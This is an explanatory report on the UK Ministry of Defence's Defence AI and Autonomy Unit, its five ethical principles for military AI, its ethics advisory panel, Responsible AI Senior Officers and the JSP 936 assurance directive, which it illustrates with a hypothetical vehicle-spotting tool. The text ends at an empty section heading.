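# The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence AI and Autonomy Unit and its policies

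## What the unit is, who has led it, and how it differs from the Defence AI Centre

The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU) is the team in the head office of the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) that writes policy and strategy on military artificial intelligence. Its frameworks cover how the armed forces and defence civil servants develop, adopt and use AI. It does not build AI systems, buy them or certify them as safe. The MOD created the unit in 2018 to help the department adopt AI and autonomous technology quickly, according to its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022). The aim was for officials to settle awkward policy questions before a technology matured, so that the questions would not delay it later.

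The MOD is both a government department and the headquarters of the armed forces. The Secretary of State for Defence, a cabinet minister, is responsible for all of it. Head office, where civil servants and military officers work together, sets policy and direction for the rest. In 2022 its two most senior civil servants were the Permanent Secretary and the Second Permanent Secretary. The Chief of the Defence Staff is the professional head of the armed forces. The Royal Navy, the Army and the Royal Air Force each have their own command. At the time of the strategy, Strategic Command ran much of what the three share, including intelligence, digital systems, logistics and medical services.

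### What counts as AI, and what the unit may decide

The unit covers a wide field because the Ministry defines AI broadly, as a family of general-purpose technologies. Any of these may let machines do tasks that ordinarily require human or other biological intelligence, especially when the machines learn from data how to do them. The Ministry does not require learning and also counts older methods such as symbolic logic and rule engines, in which programmers write the rules by hand. The definition covers both back-office tools that sort job applications and software that steers drones.

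The same strategy set out five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a human operates the machine throughout. The next three cover systems that assist an operator, systems that carry out a pre-set task once an operator starts them, and systems that act under supervision in specified conditions. At the highest, a "highly autonomous" system makes its own decisions within goals that humans have defined. The Ministry did not fix a single level of human oversight for all systems. The right level was to depend on the design, the mission and the setting.

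Within that field, the unit's main power is to define and oversee the policy frameworks for AI on behalf of the Second Permanent Secretary. The Ministry gave ethical approaches, risk thresholds and issues that cut across the department as examples. The unit is a small part of a very large organisation, and its frameworks carry weight because a senior official backs them.

Officials elsewhere in the Ministry remained responsible for personnel policy, commercial rules and the handling of intelligence. These all affect what AI the forces can use, and the officials were to work with the DAU to align them. Safety regulators and the bodies that accredit secure systems kept their authority but were told to take account of AI. The services and other budget holders were to do most of the delivery.

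The Ministry of Defence wrote that there was "no single overall owner for AI in Defence" because every part of the organisation had a role. Head office would set policy and targets, and each business unit would pursue the AI most relevant to its work. Strategic Command would make sure that the results worked together across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, while the chief information officer would look after common networks and tools. The Second Permanent Secretary and the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff would jointly chair a board to oversee all this work and review it once a year.

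The model depended on each part of the Ministry doing its share. Every command and budget holder had six months to respond formally to the strategy, and was then to write an AI plan or add AI to its existing plans. Two and a half years later the House of Commons Defence Committee, in *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025), could not tell which had responded. Only the Army had published a full AI strategy. The Navy had a "roadmap" but kept it private. The Ministry told the MPs that the individual plans were maturing rapidly, which may well have been true, but outsiders could not check.

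### The Defence AI Centre

People most easily confuse the DAU with the Defence AI Centre (DAIC). Boris Johnson, then prime minister, announced the centre in 2020, and it reached initial operating capability, meaning that it could begin useful work, in April 2022. Air Commodore David Rowland led it at the start. It brought together expertise from Defence Digital, which runs the MOD's IT; the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory; and the Future Capability Group of Defence Equipment and Support, the MOD's procurement arm.

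The DAIC is the Ministry's focal point for AI research, development and technical advice. Its job is to promote AI across the forces, help projects grow from trials into working systems, and supply shared data services and expertise so that each armed service does not have to build its own. It also took on the technical strategy and the handbooks for people who build AI, and became home to a new "Head of AI Profession" responsible for skills. RAND Europe, a policy research institute, said in evidence published by the UK Parliament that the DAU focuses on policy and the DAIC on delivery.

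Suppose the Army wants software to pick out vehicles in drone footage. Under the 2022 arrangements, the DAU's frameworks would govern the ethical approach and how much risk the Army could accept. The DAIC could advise on technical standards and lend tools or a development environment. The Army would normally pay for the software and run the project, and the existing safety authorities would keep their role in judging whether it was fit to use.

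The responsibilities of the DAU and the DAIC overlap in places. The Ministry made them jointly responsible for the "strategic coherence" of its AI work, which is a vague remit. It also gave head office, the DAIC, the procurement arm and the Defence Safety Authority the shared task of designing a system for testing and certifying AI. So the DAU may help write the rules for certification even though it certifies nothing itself.

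### Who runs the unit and to whom it answers

In 2022 the DAU was part of Defence Science and Technology, within head office, and reported through the Second Permanent Secretary. It still did in March 2024, when Paul Lincoln, who then held that post, gave evidence to the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee for *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2024) and described the DAU as a policy unit in head office "which reports into me".

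Dr Chris Moore-Bick was head of the unit by December 2025. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), which record a meeting between officials and outside advisers on AI ethics, list Moore-Bick as both head of the DAU and Head of Defence Science and Technology Policy. Moore-Bick already held the second post, which is the broader of the two, in January 2024. Combining the posts has an advantage because AI policy and research policy overlap a good deal, but it also means that running the DAU was not a full-time job for its head, at least by the end of 2025.

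According to the same minutes, Moore-Bick briefed the panel on changes in the department and asked for advice on updating the Ministry's policy on responsible AI. After members politely complained that the Ministry did not make enough time for them, the unit took on the task of planning regular meetings.

### Parliament asks who is in charge

The DAU writes policy for the Ministry, which has no owner of AI, and at the March 2024 hearing MPs asked who was responsible. Emma Lewell-Buck, who chaired it, read out a list of bodies and strategies that included the DAU, the DAIC, Defence Digital and the promised skills framework, then asked, "Who is in charge of all of this? Is it the DAU ..." Witnesses had told the inquiry of a "say-do gap" between what the Ministry announced and what it did.

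James Cartlidge, then the minister for defence procurement, answered that the Secretary of State was ultimately in charge and that Lincoln was responsible day to day. Lincoln added that Lieutenant General Rob Magowan, a deputy chief of the defence staff, oversaw the organisations that delivered military equipment, and that the chief information officer looked after digital coherence. Lincoln said the DAU was responsible for "championing, integrating and delivering coherence across the organisation as a whole". Two years earlier, the Ministry had given the job of championing AI to the DAIC, so Lincoln's description blurred the two bodies and the MPs' confusion is understandable.

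John Spellar, a Labour member, said that AI was a relatively small part of Lincoln's many duties and asked who was going round the department asking each section what AI could do for it. Lincoln replied that the Ministry used a hub-and-spoke model, in which the centre set policy and standards, individual budget holders delivered, and Lincoln chaired a group that followed their progress. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, the deputy commander of Strategic Command, defended the arrangement as a trade-off. Units with an urgent mission want to buy their own tools and move fast, but a department that lets them all do so pays for the same cloud service many times and ends up with systems that cannot exchange data.

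The general election of July 2024 interrupted the inquiry, and the full House of Commons Defence Committee finished it in the new Parliament. In its report of January 2025, the committee found that responsibility for AI was "diffuse" and that this made the Ministry's approach less coordinated than it should be. Most of the evidence concerned the DAIC rather than the DAU. The trade body techUK did not know whether the DAIC could require the services to follow a particular approach, or how it related to the services' own AI centres. Some witnesses were unsure whether the DAIC had a building. The committee also noted that the head of the DAIC was a one-star officer, three grades below the Chief of the Defence Staff, and took this as a sign that the DAIC could do little to influence the rest of the forces.

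Witnesses disagreed about who should lead the Ministry's AI work. The consultancies KBR and Frazer-Nash wanted the Ministry to name one senior official to coordinate it. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, thought that an official responsible only for AI would produce "a lot of conferences and talk about the abstract", and that the Chief of the Defence Staff should lead the work instead. The Committee largely agreed with Stringer. It recommended that the Chief of the Defence Staff lead the transformation of the armed forces, with AI as a major part of it. It also recommended that Strategic Command keep the services' systems compatible and that the DAIC have its own premises.

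These recommendations cover getting AI into use but do not address who should decide the limits on that use, which is the DAU's area of work. The Committee had chosen not to take evidence on the ethics of AI weapons because a House of Lords committee had recently covered the subject. The House of Commons Defence Committee published the government's reply, *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025), on 4 April 2025.

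### The 2025 reorganisation

By then the structure that Lincoln had described was changing. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 launched a Strategic Defence Review alongside a reorganisation of the department called Defence Reform. Moore-Bick told the ethics panel in December 2025 that the main changes had taken effect but officials were still working out the detailed mechanics and relationships. They had not yet confirmed who would chair the panel in future. The Ministry's chief scientific adviser chaired that day's meeting in place of the director general for transformation.

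*Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a memo to all staff dated 10 June 2026, shows the Ministry of Defence's new top team. Its five signatories were the Defence Secretary, the Chief of the Defence Staff, the Permanent Secretary, the National Armaments Director and the Chief of Defence Nuclear. The Second Permanent Secretary, to whom the DAU reported in 2024, did not sign it. This does not prove that the unit's reporting line has changed, but Lincoln's 2024 account of it may be out of date.

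The unit also fell behind on its central task during the upheaval. In 2022 the Ministry had promised that the DAU would lead a refresh of the AI strategy after two years, which meant mid-2024. The strategy had come out five months before ChatGPT, and the company Faculty AI told MPs that progress in large language models had already made some of the strategy's key assumptions obsolete. Yet in December 2025 Moore-Bick was still presenting "emerging thinking" on a new approach. The June 2026 memo promised a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI", with detailed plans from each area of the department to follow.

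### Taskforce RAID

On the day of the memo, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, launched the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, or Taskforce RAID, to get AI to the armed forces faster. It reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton. At least for delivery, this is close to what the Defence Committee asked for in 2025, which was a direct line to the top of the armed forces instead of reliance on a one-star officer's ability to persuade others.

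The UK Government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* announced that the taskforce would have exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls. Knighton (2026) explained in *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* that these let it recruit outside the normal process, sign contracts and spend money without several layers of approval, and take problems straight to senior decision-makers. It has four projects: combining intelligence from many sources, mapping the electromagnetic signals on a battlefield, automating parts of military planning, and building swarms of AI-enabled drones. Knighton said the taskforce had already sped up delivery of AI models for detecting things underwater.

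None of the listed exemptions covers AI policy. The government stated that the taskforce would work within strict policies and assurance processes, like all other AI activity in defence, and Knighton said that the forces would not compromise on responsible use. On paper, therefore, the frameworks that the DAU oversees apply to the taskforce.

It is harder to judge how firmly the rules bind the taskforce in practice. Spending approvals are slow, but they let someone outside a project ask whether the team has followed the rules, and the taskforce needs fewer of them. Knighton credited the underwater project partly to "policy freedoms", without saying which policies he meant, and told the audience that "the greater the opportunity, the greater the risks we should be prepared to run". The government promised a new advisory group of technical, ethical and operational experts to support the work,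 but did not explain who would check the taskforce's compliance. Neither the announcement nor Knighton's speech mentioned the DAU.

The pressure to move fast has continued since Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer, whose government set up the taskforce. In August 2026 Burnham signed an agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, put planned spending on autonomous systems at more than $6.6 billion by 2030. They argued that the government should match it with mandatory testing and openness about how the forces put AI into use.

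## The 2022 policy statement and its five ethical principles

The frameworks that apply to Taskforce RAID build on a 13-page policy statement, the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). It was published on 15 June 2022, the same day as the AI strategy. In a statement to Parliament that day (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2022), the government called the policy statement a "robust controls framework" for all military systems that use AI. That description was generous, because the document contains five broad ethical principles and a long argument for adopting AI ambitiously, but few procedures. The detailed rules followed in 2024, in a directive called JSP 936.

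### Who drafted the principles

The Ministry worked on the principles for over 18 months with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that dealt with the responsible use of data and AI, and they consulted more than 100 experts. According to the CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), the organisers also wanted to hear from critics of defence. They ran workshops in which people from universities, industry and the military imagined future uses of military AI and worked out how the government should respond. Officials also held interviews and roundtables, and tested the drafts on hypothetical cases.

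The best evidence of the DAU's part in drafting the principles is the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021), which cover the panel's first meeting on 1 March 2021. Chris Moore-Bick, then head of science and technology policy, told members that the unit "has created a set of ethical principles". A DAU official presented the latest draft and asked for comments on particular phrases. The unit was also the panel's secretariat. The DAU therefore probably led the early drafting, with the CDEI as its partner. The Ministry does not appear to have said who wrote the rest of the statement, which gives the DAU only a supporting role in developing policy for the Second Permanent Secretary.

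The draft changed after that meeting, often as panel members had wanted. The draft's first principle was "Humanity". Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford specialist in digital ethics, thought this so uncontroversial that it could distract from the wide range of uses the principles had to cover. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns on the harm weapons do, agreed it was a problem and said it overlapped with international humanitarian law. The final version has "human-centricity", which calls for assessing effects on people. "Accountability" became "responsibility" after Taddeo argued that moral responsibility should underpin accountability. Several members also wanted to separate human control from accountability, but the published text still covers both under one principle.

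### What the principles require

The vehicle-spotting software from the previous section is a useful test of the five principles. Suppose it scans drone footage and flags possible military vehicles to an analyst, who decides what to pass on to a commander.

*Human-centricity* means the team must assess the tool's effects on people, good and bad, for as long as it is in use. Those people include the analyst and the soldiers whom an early warning might save. They also include anyone in a lorry that the software mistakes for a missile launcher, since the Ministry of Defence wrote that even targets of military action must be treated with respect. The team should make the effects as positive as possible while taking account of military necessity. It may then reject the tool or conclude that the ethical case for using it is strong.

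*Responsibility* covers who is accountable for the tool and how they control it. Someone must be responsible for each risk, from the choice of training footage to the decision to use the software in a new region. The forces may not deploy it without clear lines of accountability, and the official responsible for safety should refuse it unless satisfied that they can exercise enough control.

*Understanding* concerns what those people know. The analyst should know what the software is for, where it should not be used and how it tends to fail. A commander might answer for the tool without knowing that its developers had trained it only on desert footage, which would satisfy responsibility on paper but not understanding. A technician who knows every weakness of the software but has no say in its use has understanding without responsibility.

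A recent American case suggests how much this can matter. In February 2026 a US missile strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, killed at least 157 people, most of them children. *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026), by Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against military AI, draws on a Bloomberg investigation. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff had expected Maven, the American AI targeting system, to flag out-of-date intelligence. The school had once been part of a military site, but a wall had separated them for at least nine years. The official American investigation had not yet come out, so the account rests on anonymous sources. If the account is right, people were in charge at every stage, but some misunderstood what their software did.

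*Reliability* means that the tool performs as expected within agreed limits, resists attack and continues to do so as conditions change. *Bias and harm mitigation* requires the team to look for unintended harm, including harm from a tool that meets its specification. Suppose the Army asks for 95 per cent accuracy and gets it, but most of the errors involve ambulances. The tool is reliable by the agreed measure, but the team has failed to mitigate harm. Conversely, a tool that keeps crashing before it flags anything would be unreliable but might not hurt anyone.

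The CDEI's summary of the reliability principle, published on the same day, was stricter than the Ministry's own. It said systems had to be "safe" as well as reliable, robust and secure, and had to be regularly monitored and audited. The Ministry's headline version left out safety and audits, though its explanatory text called for regular testing and a separate part of the statement covered safety.

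The principles can also conflict. Suppose one version of the software finds more vehicles but nobody can explain its choices, while another shows the analyst what it has recognised but misses more vehicles. The reliability principle favours the first version, and the understanding principle favours the second. The Ministry accepted that some machine learning is hard to explain and allowed teams to audit a system's outputs instead of its workings, provided this satisfies the people accountable for the system. The first version is permissible on that condition, but the statement does not rank the principles, so it does not settle which version is better.

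The choice is harder when troops need equipment quickly. In May 2024 officials asked the panel how the Ministry should handle AI in such urgent purchases. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) record a suggestion that explanation could partly make up for shorter testing. For example, if there is no time to establish how predictable the vehicle tool is, the analyst would need to see more of its reasoning. But the minutes record a warning that giving up robustness and reliability for speed would be "questionable". Those present also said that teams would have to find acceptable trade-offs and that no checklist could do this for them. This is sensible, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever runs the project.

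### The case for exploring ideas first

In much of the statement, the Ministry argued against ruling out uses of AI too early. It reasoned that AI is a general-purpose tool, that engineers can deal with its risks during design and use, and that clear rules give teams the confidence to be ambitious. The Ministry concluded that it should explore ideas instead of discarding them "when they are still on the drawing board". It accepted that some would later prove impossible to deliver safely and responsibly.

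For the first premise, the Ministry borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who called AI "the new electricity". The Ministry wanted planners to think about AI in a similar way to electricity. People who plan a major new system start with what they want it to do, not with whether using electricity will make it irresponsible, because they expect to deal with electrical safety through design, manufacture, use and disposal.

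The Ministry conceded that there were "important differences" between AI and electricity. One is that AI can learn, and two pages later the statement lists the risk that AI may behave unpredictably in new environments or as it adapts. AI systems also differ greatly from one another. In *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, a response from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and two academic centres a week after publication, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues compared a simple statistical model that stays fixed after training with a system that goes on learning in use. The electricity comparison suits the first much better than the second, but the Ministry has kept it. When an MP asked in January 2026 what assessment the DAU had made of AI's role in targeting, the defence minister Luke Pollard replied a few days later, calling AI a "general-purpose enabling technology". His reply, reproduced in Parallel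 Parliament's *Defence* (2026), did not mention any assessment by the unit.

The second premise is that problems often come from how a system works rather than what it is for, so engineers can "design out" the problems and test the result, while limits set at the start could be arbitrary and soon out of date. This is the weakest part of the argument, because it depends on tests that can find the problems. Whittlestone and colleagues objected that existing safety regimes were often inadequate for modern AI. They asked the Ministry to re-examine those regimes and to explain how it would avoid putting AI into weapons and command systems too soon. The Ministry acknowledged that AI posed new difficulties for testing and certification, but described the safety problem as broadly "not a new challenge".

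Drone Wars UK's *Military AI MoD's timid approach to challenging ethical issues* (2023) also raised a practical objection, that the Ministry was pressing ahead with AI systems while it still lacked the tools to apply its ethics. Cole and Wilkinson made a similar point in October 2026, warning that fast investment without guardrails might undermine the security it was meant to buy.

The third premise, that clear rules help teams move faster, has more support. In the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), officials reported that JSP 936 had let teams pursue AI projects with greater confidence and had helped suppliers understand what the Ministry wanted. This is plausible, but the Ministry was judging its own policy, and officials credited the detailed rules of 2024 more than the broad principles of 2022. Clarity can also be a reason for firm prohibitions, since a team that knows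 a use is forbidden will not spend two years developing it. Whittlestone and colleagues accepted that the Ministry would have to decide many cases individually, but wanted it to set some red lines in advance for consistency.

The Ministry responds to calls for caution by saying that it "might be unethical not to use AI". If the vehicle tool would spot an ambush that a tired analyst would miss, people could die because it wasn't used. This is a good answer to a general reluctance to use AI, but a less convincing one to a proposed limit on a specific use, because the benefit depends on the tool working, and nobody knows at the design stage whether it will. That uncertainty is a reason to keep investigating, but also a reason not to assume yet that the tool will save lives.

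The Ministry does accept some early limits. The 2022 statement rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. At the panel's May 2024 meeting, the Submarine Delivery Agency repeated a public commitment to keep nuclear weapons under human control however the forces use AI. The disagreement is therefore about how many such limits to set and how early.

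Whittlestone and colleagues, who had commented on drafts of the strategy and welcomed much of it, also recommended that the Ministry recruit specialists in AI ethics and safety and set up a panel on extreme risks. They suggested that it consider the "three lines" model common in business, in which some staff manage risks, others oversee them and a third group checks both independently. They thought the ethics panel could help with outside scrutiny, but that the Ministry needed clearer ways to be held to account.

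### The AI Ethics Advisory Panel

The Ministry set up the panel in 2021 and chose its members. Of the fifteen members listed in 2022, five were senior officials or officers of the Ministry, including the Second Permanent Secretary as chair. Of the ten outside members, five were academics in law, ethics and computer science. The others included Moyes, Nick Colosimo of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, and Merel Ekelhof, who worked at the US Department of Defense but attended in a personal capacity. Six of the ten outside members attended both the first and eleventh meetings.

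The panel can advise and criticise but cannot decide anything. According to the Ministry of Defence's web page on the panel, as it stood in August 2026, it is not a formal board within the department. Its remit also had a large gap. When the statement came out, the panel had played no part in making policy on autonomous weapons or AI safety, arguably the two areas where outside criticism mattered most. Moyes had worked on autonomous weapons for years. The gap narrowed a little at the December 2025 meeting, when members discussed software that helps commanders choose targets, though they were commenting on a guest's research and not on a draft policy.

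In 2021 officials expected the panel to settle into quarterly meetings. By 3 December 2025 it had met eleven times, compared with about twenty on a quarterly schedule, and the last two meetings were almost ten months apart. Drone Wars UK thought the members were keen and blamed the Ministry for the panel's early lack of progress. The possibility of conflicts of interest came up at the first meeting, but more than three years later the DAU was still planning to collect details of members' interests for publication.

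The panel depended on officials to call meetings and could not make them take its advice, but it was still useful. It commented on the draft principles and reviewed the Army's and the Submarine Delivery Agency's plans for putting the policy into practice.

### The planned update and the panel's successor

At the December 2025 meeting, Moore-Bick, by then head of the DAU, presented early ideas for updating the policy statement. Large language models had spread since 2022, and the Strategic Defence Review had called for much more use of AI. According to the Ministry of Defence's minutes, the update was a chance to reaffirm the ethical principles and strengthen the policy around them, possibly with more on resilience and clearer governance.

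Members wanted the new policy to cover cyber security and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Both would test the 2022 principles. In the vehicle example, the analyst sees each flag before anyone acts on it. An agent that also gathered the footage, compared it with other intelligence and drafted a report would leave the analyst fewer chances to notice an error. An attacker who corrupted one step could also affect all the later ones.

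They also asked for ways for people to dispute the system's output. The guest speaker, Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, said that a false result from decision-support software does harm only if someone believes it and acts on it, so users must be able to challenge, correct or ignore it. In the discussion afterwards, speakers warned against looking only at the final targeting decision, since AI used earlier can shape that decision without anyone noticing. They suggested that future military doctrine could cover how to trace where AI had influenced a series of smaller choices and who had checked them.

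Some of the advice favoured faster adoption. Members wanted the update to stress the ethical risks of not using AI, while taking account of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily. They asked for real case studies and some discussion of artificial general intelligence. They also asked to meet more often.

The Ministry does not appear to have published a revised policy by December 2026, so the 2022 principles still stand. In March 2026 the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, safe, responsible* (2022) web page showed no changes since publication. In April Pollard told Parliament, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026), that the Ministry bought and deployed AI in line with its "published Ethical Principles". The "Defence Strategic Approach to AI" promised in the June memo may contain the update.

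The panel's future is less clear. When the UK Government launched Taskforce RAID in June 2026, it promised an AI Expert Advisory Group "building on the foundations" of the ethics panel. Its members would include specialists in ethics, frontier AI, other technical subjects and putting systems into use. By the autumn, Drone Wars UK had written that the new group had replaced the panel and remarked that the Ministry apparently preferred experts to ethics. The government's announcement did not say that the panel would close, and in August the Ministry's web page still described it as active. The government does not appear to have published the new group's members or terms of reference, so it is not yet known whether it will advise on autonomous weapons or how often it will meet.

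## Responsible AI Senior Officers and the rules they apply

The ethics panel can only advise. Each component organisation of the Ministry, such as the Army or the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), has a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who must make sure that people follow the 2022 principles.

The principles called for clear human responsibility for every AI system, and the Ministry took about two years to assign that responsibility to named senior people. In May 2024 Moore-Bick told the panel that every defence organisation was nominating an "AI Ethics Senior Accountable Officer" to build the right culture, according to the Ministry of Defence's minutes. By late September there were 18 of them, now called Responsible AI Senior Officers (RAISOs). The Ministry's minutes of that month's meeting describe them as "in the foothills". They were still working out how to fit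 AI into their organisations' existing reporting and how to find people to coordinate the work.

Responsible AI Senior Officers apply the rules in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), a directive for the whole department. Staff had an internal version by May 2024. The public version of Part 1, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is dated November of that year.

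### What a RAISO does

A RAISO must make sure that every AI project in their organisation has appropriate assurance, meaning an evidence-based argument that lets a decision-maker judge how far to trust a system. The RAISO decides which roles the organisation needs and makes sure there is a way to report problems upwards. When a project trades ethical risk against military need, the RAISO must make sure that someone has identified and managed the risk. The RAISO must be satisfied that AI obtained from other countries meets British policy.

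Several other people have duties that sound similar to the RAISO's. For the vehicle-spotting software, developers build the tool and run the first tests, a separate team verifies the results, and safety authorities judge whether the tool is safe to use. The senior responsible owner answers for the project as a whole, and must tell the RAISO about it if the risk is medium or high. A duty holder answers for the safety of people whom a military activity could endanger. The RAISO answers for whether the Army has arrangements to make all of this happen. In its October 2025 report on the scheme, the Ministry of Defence called the RAISO's role "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical".

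When one organisation hands an AI system to another, JSP 936 requires the receiving organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) to "understand and accept the risk of using the product". The RAISO can presumably refuse to accept that risk, which would be something close to a veto, although the directive does not call it one. In December 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence's minutes, members of the ethics panel suggested case studies that would show who makes decisions besides the RAISOs, so they seem to have found the division of labour hard to see from outside.

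The job also varies with the organisation. The Single Source Regulations Office (SSRO) oversees the pricing of defence contracts awarded without competition. Its RAISO gives staff expert guidance on ethics, and a working group reviews risks. Much of the SSRO's AI policy concerns staff checking documents for accuracy and bias. The Army's RAISO must also consider drones and targeting.

### Who wrote the guidance

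Organisations that need direction on JSP 936 go to the DAU about policy and to the DAIC about technical questions. The director general for delivery and strategy, at the time Alison Stevenson, owned the directive, and the DAU and the DAIC managed it together.

In JSP 936 the Ministry credited the DAU alone with a first set of practical tools: a guide to reviewing ethical risks, ways of tracking them, and assurance questions for each stage of a system's life. But the September 2024 minutes credit Dstl with developing the risk toolkit, so the DAU was probably in charge of the work without writing all of it. The DAU and the DAIC were jointly writing guidance on the evidence teams need to show compliance. The Ministry also issued internal guidance on the RAISO role, but the directive does not name its author.

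The DAIC later published the AI Practitioner's Handbook (AIPH) for people who build and supply AI. *AI and Defence*, Whittaker's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the handbook's templates for "model cards", which briefly record a model's purpose, performance and limits, and "system cards", which cover the larger system around the model. The handbook also sets out who should pass a problem to whom, from the development team to the senior responsible owner and the RAISO. Suppliers do not have to appoint their own RAISOs. When Whittaker wrote, the DAIC had not finished the part on law, ethics and governance.

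### What JSP 936 requires

The directive covers AI that the Ministry develops or buys for a defence need, including software that recognises objects in surveillance footage and language models used in human resources. It excludes search engines, predictive text and common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot where the risk from their output is low. AI that the Ministry buys must meet the same standard as AI it develops itself. Pollard repeated this to MPs in October 2025, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament.

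Within that scope, "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" marks good practice. Every project must assess its ethical risks at the start and again whenever a material change alters them. It must also take legal advice at the start and identify everyone the system could affect. Tests must cover the conditions in which the forces will use the system, including edge cases, and must show that it behaves safely outside those conditions. The team must then monitor the system in use. If severe harm is occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, the organisation must stop developing or using the system until it can manage the risk. If confidence in a system is too hard to establish, the Ministry must not adopt AI for the task.

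Some of the safeguards that outsiders might care about most are only recommended. Projects with significant ethical risk "should" have an independent ethics check and an ethics manager, who may also have another job, such as safety manager. Teams that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it if they assess and manage the extra risk. In the cover note, Stevenson's department described the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist.

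The level of ethical risk determines who has to approve a project:

| Ethical risk remaining after safeguards | Who considers the case |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A department-wide body, such as the Investment Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The component organisation, which may delegate the decision |

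A project with a small budget can therefore reach ministers if its ethical risk is high enough. The directive also calls for special attention to AI "in kinetic effects", meaning physical force, and AI in novel or contentious applications. These cases go to the DAU when the ethical risk is high enough to need an owner at the top of the department.

Teams set the rating by combining the likelihood of harm with its severity, assuming that the planned safeguards are in place and work as intended. There is a good reason for this, since a dangerous tool with excellent safeguards may need less attention than a mediocre one with none. But the assumption is also the weak point, because early in a project nobody has tested the safeguards. A team that is too optimistic about them will give its project a lower rating, and fewer senior people will then look at it.

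The full method for reaching a rating is not public. Part 2 of the directive is the risk assessment toolkit and is "not currently available to the general public", according to the *JSP 936* page on the website for a set of AI ethics training cards made in collaboration with Dstl. The September 2024 minutes outline the method. In the first stage, a team uses a five-question template, question sheets on each principle and a library of examples to list benefits, risks and remedies. Projects that score medium or higher go to a second stage with specialists, and those that score high or very high need more senior approval with help from ethics experts. These labels do not match the five ratings in Part 1, and the public documents do not explain how one set converts into the other.

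### One system from proposal to annual statement

Suppose the Army wants to buy the vehicle-spotting software. The steps in this hypothetical case come from JSP 936 and the outline of the toolkit.

The project team first confirms that the tool is in scope, as the directive lists this kind of software as an example. It identifies the Army's RAISO, takes legal advice and records why AI is better than the current method of having analysts watch the footage. It then lists the people affected, including analysts, soldiers and civilian lorry drivers near the fighting.

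In the ethical risk assessment, the team concludes that a false match could contribute to an attack on a civilian lorry, a risk it would rate as severe without safeguards. It plans to have an analyst check every match against a second source and to block the software from reporting anything when the picture is poor. With both safeguards working, the team rates the remaining risk as major rather than moderate, a difference that may depend on how carefully a tired analyst will check matches late in a shift. Because the risk is rated major, the case goes to a department-wide committee. The Army could have approved the project itself if the rating had been moderate.

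The team may also need to consult the DAU. The software may inform decisions about what to attack, although it does not fire anything, and Part 1 does not define "kinetic effects" precisely enough to settle whether informing those decisions counts. An official who was unsure could still refer the tool as novel or contentious.

During development, the supplier trains the model on one set of footage, and a separate team verifies it on another. If all the training footage came from deserts, the team must either test the tool in forests and towns or limit its approved use to deserts. The test results, the record of where the footage came from and the risk log become the evidence for later decisions.

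Suppose the Ministry's procurement arm managed the development of an AI tool that identifies military vehicles for the Army. Before handing it over, the procurement arm's Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) must check that the Army has people accountable for it, and the Army's RAISO must understand and accept the risk. Once the tool is in service, the Army monitors its performance. Moving it to a new region requires another check of how people control it and who is responsible. If it begins to mistake ambulances for military vehicles and this severely harms people, the Army must withdraw it until the right people have reviewed it.

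Once a year, the Army's executive board must give the Second Permanent Secretary a "Statement of AI Ethical Assurance", backed by auditable evidence. The statement covers the whole organisation, so the vehicle tool would be one item among many. A year later, the Ministry wrote in its October 2025 report that the RAISO submits the statement. Most likely, the RAISO prepares it and the board is answerable for it, but the discrepancy matters if a statement turns out to be wrong.

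### Why the Ministry leaves most risks to local managers

Most AI projects will never reach the Second Permanent Secretary, because the Ministry's policy is to manage risks "at the lowest appropriate level". The Ministry defends this as a balance between speed and safeguards, and partly on the grounds that the people closest to a system know how it is used. The people who know how analysts use drone footage, for example, are in the Army. This knowledge matters because each team has to apply the principles to its own case. The directive does not list acceptable systems, since the Ministry kept its 2022 view that what matters is how a system works.

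The other argument is that the forces already manage dangerous equipment this way. The Submarine Delivery Agency told the ethics panel in May 2024 that it would fit AI into its established safety processes. A separate system for AI could duplicate that work and leave people unsure which process to follow. In its contribution to the 2025 report, the Army similarly asked for governance that was not "overly bureaucratic".

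This is reasonable for scheduling software and most other routine uses. It is less reassuring for borderline cases, because the people who want a system are also the first to judge whether anyone more senior should examine it. It also requires every organisation to have staff who can recognise a serious AI risk, and the RAISOs' own statements suggest that many have too few.

### The October 2025 report

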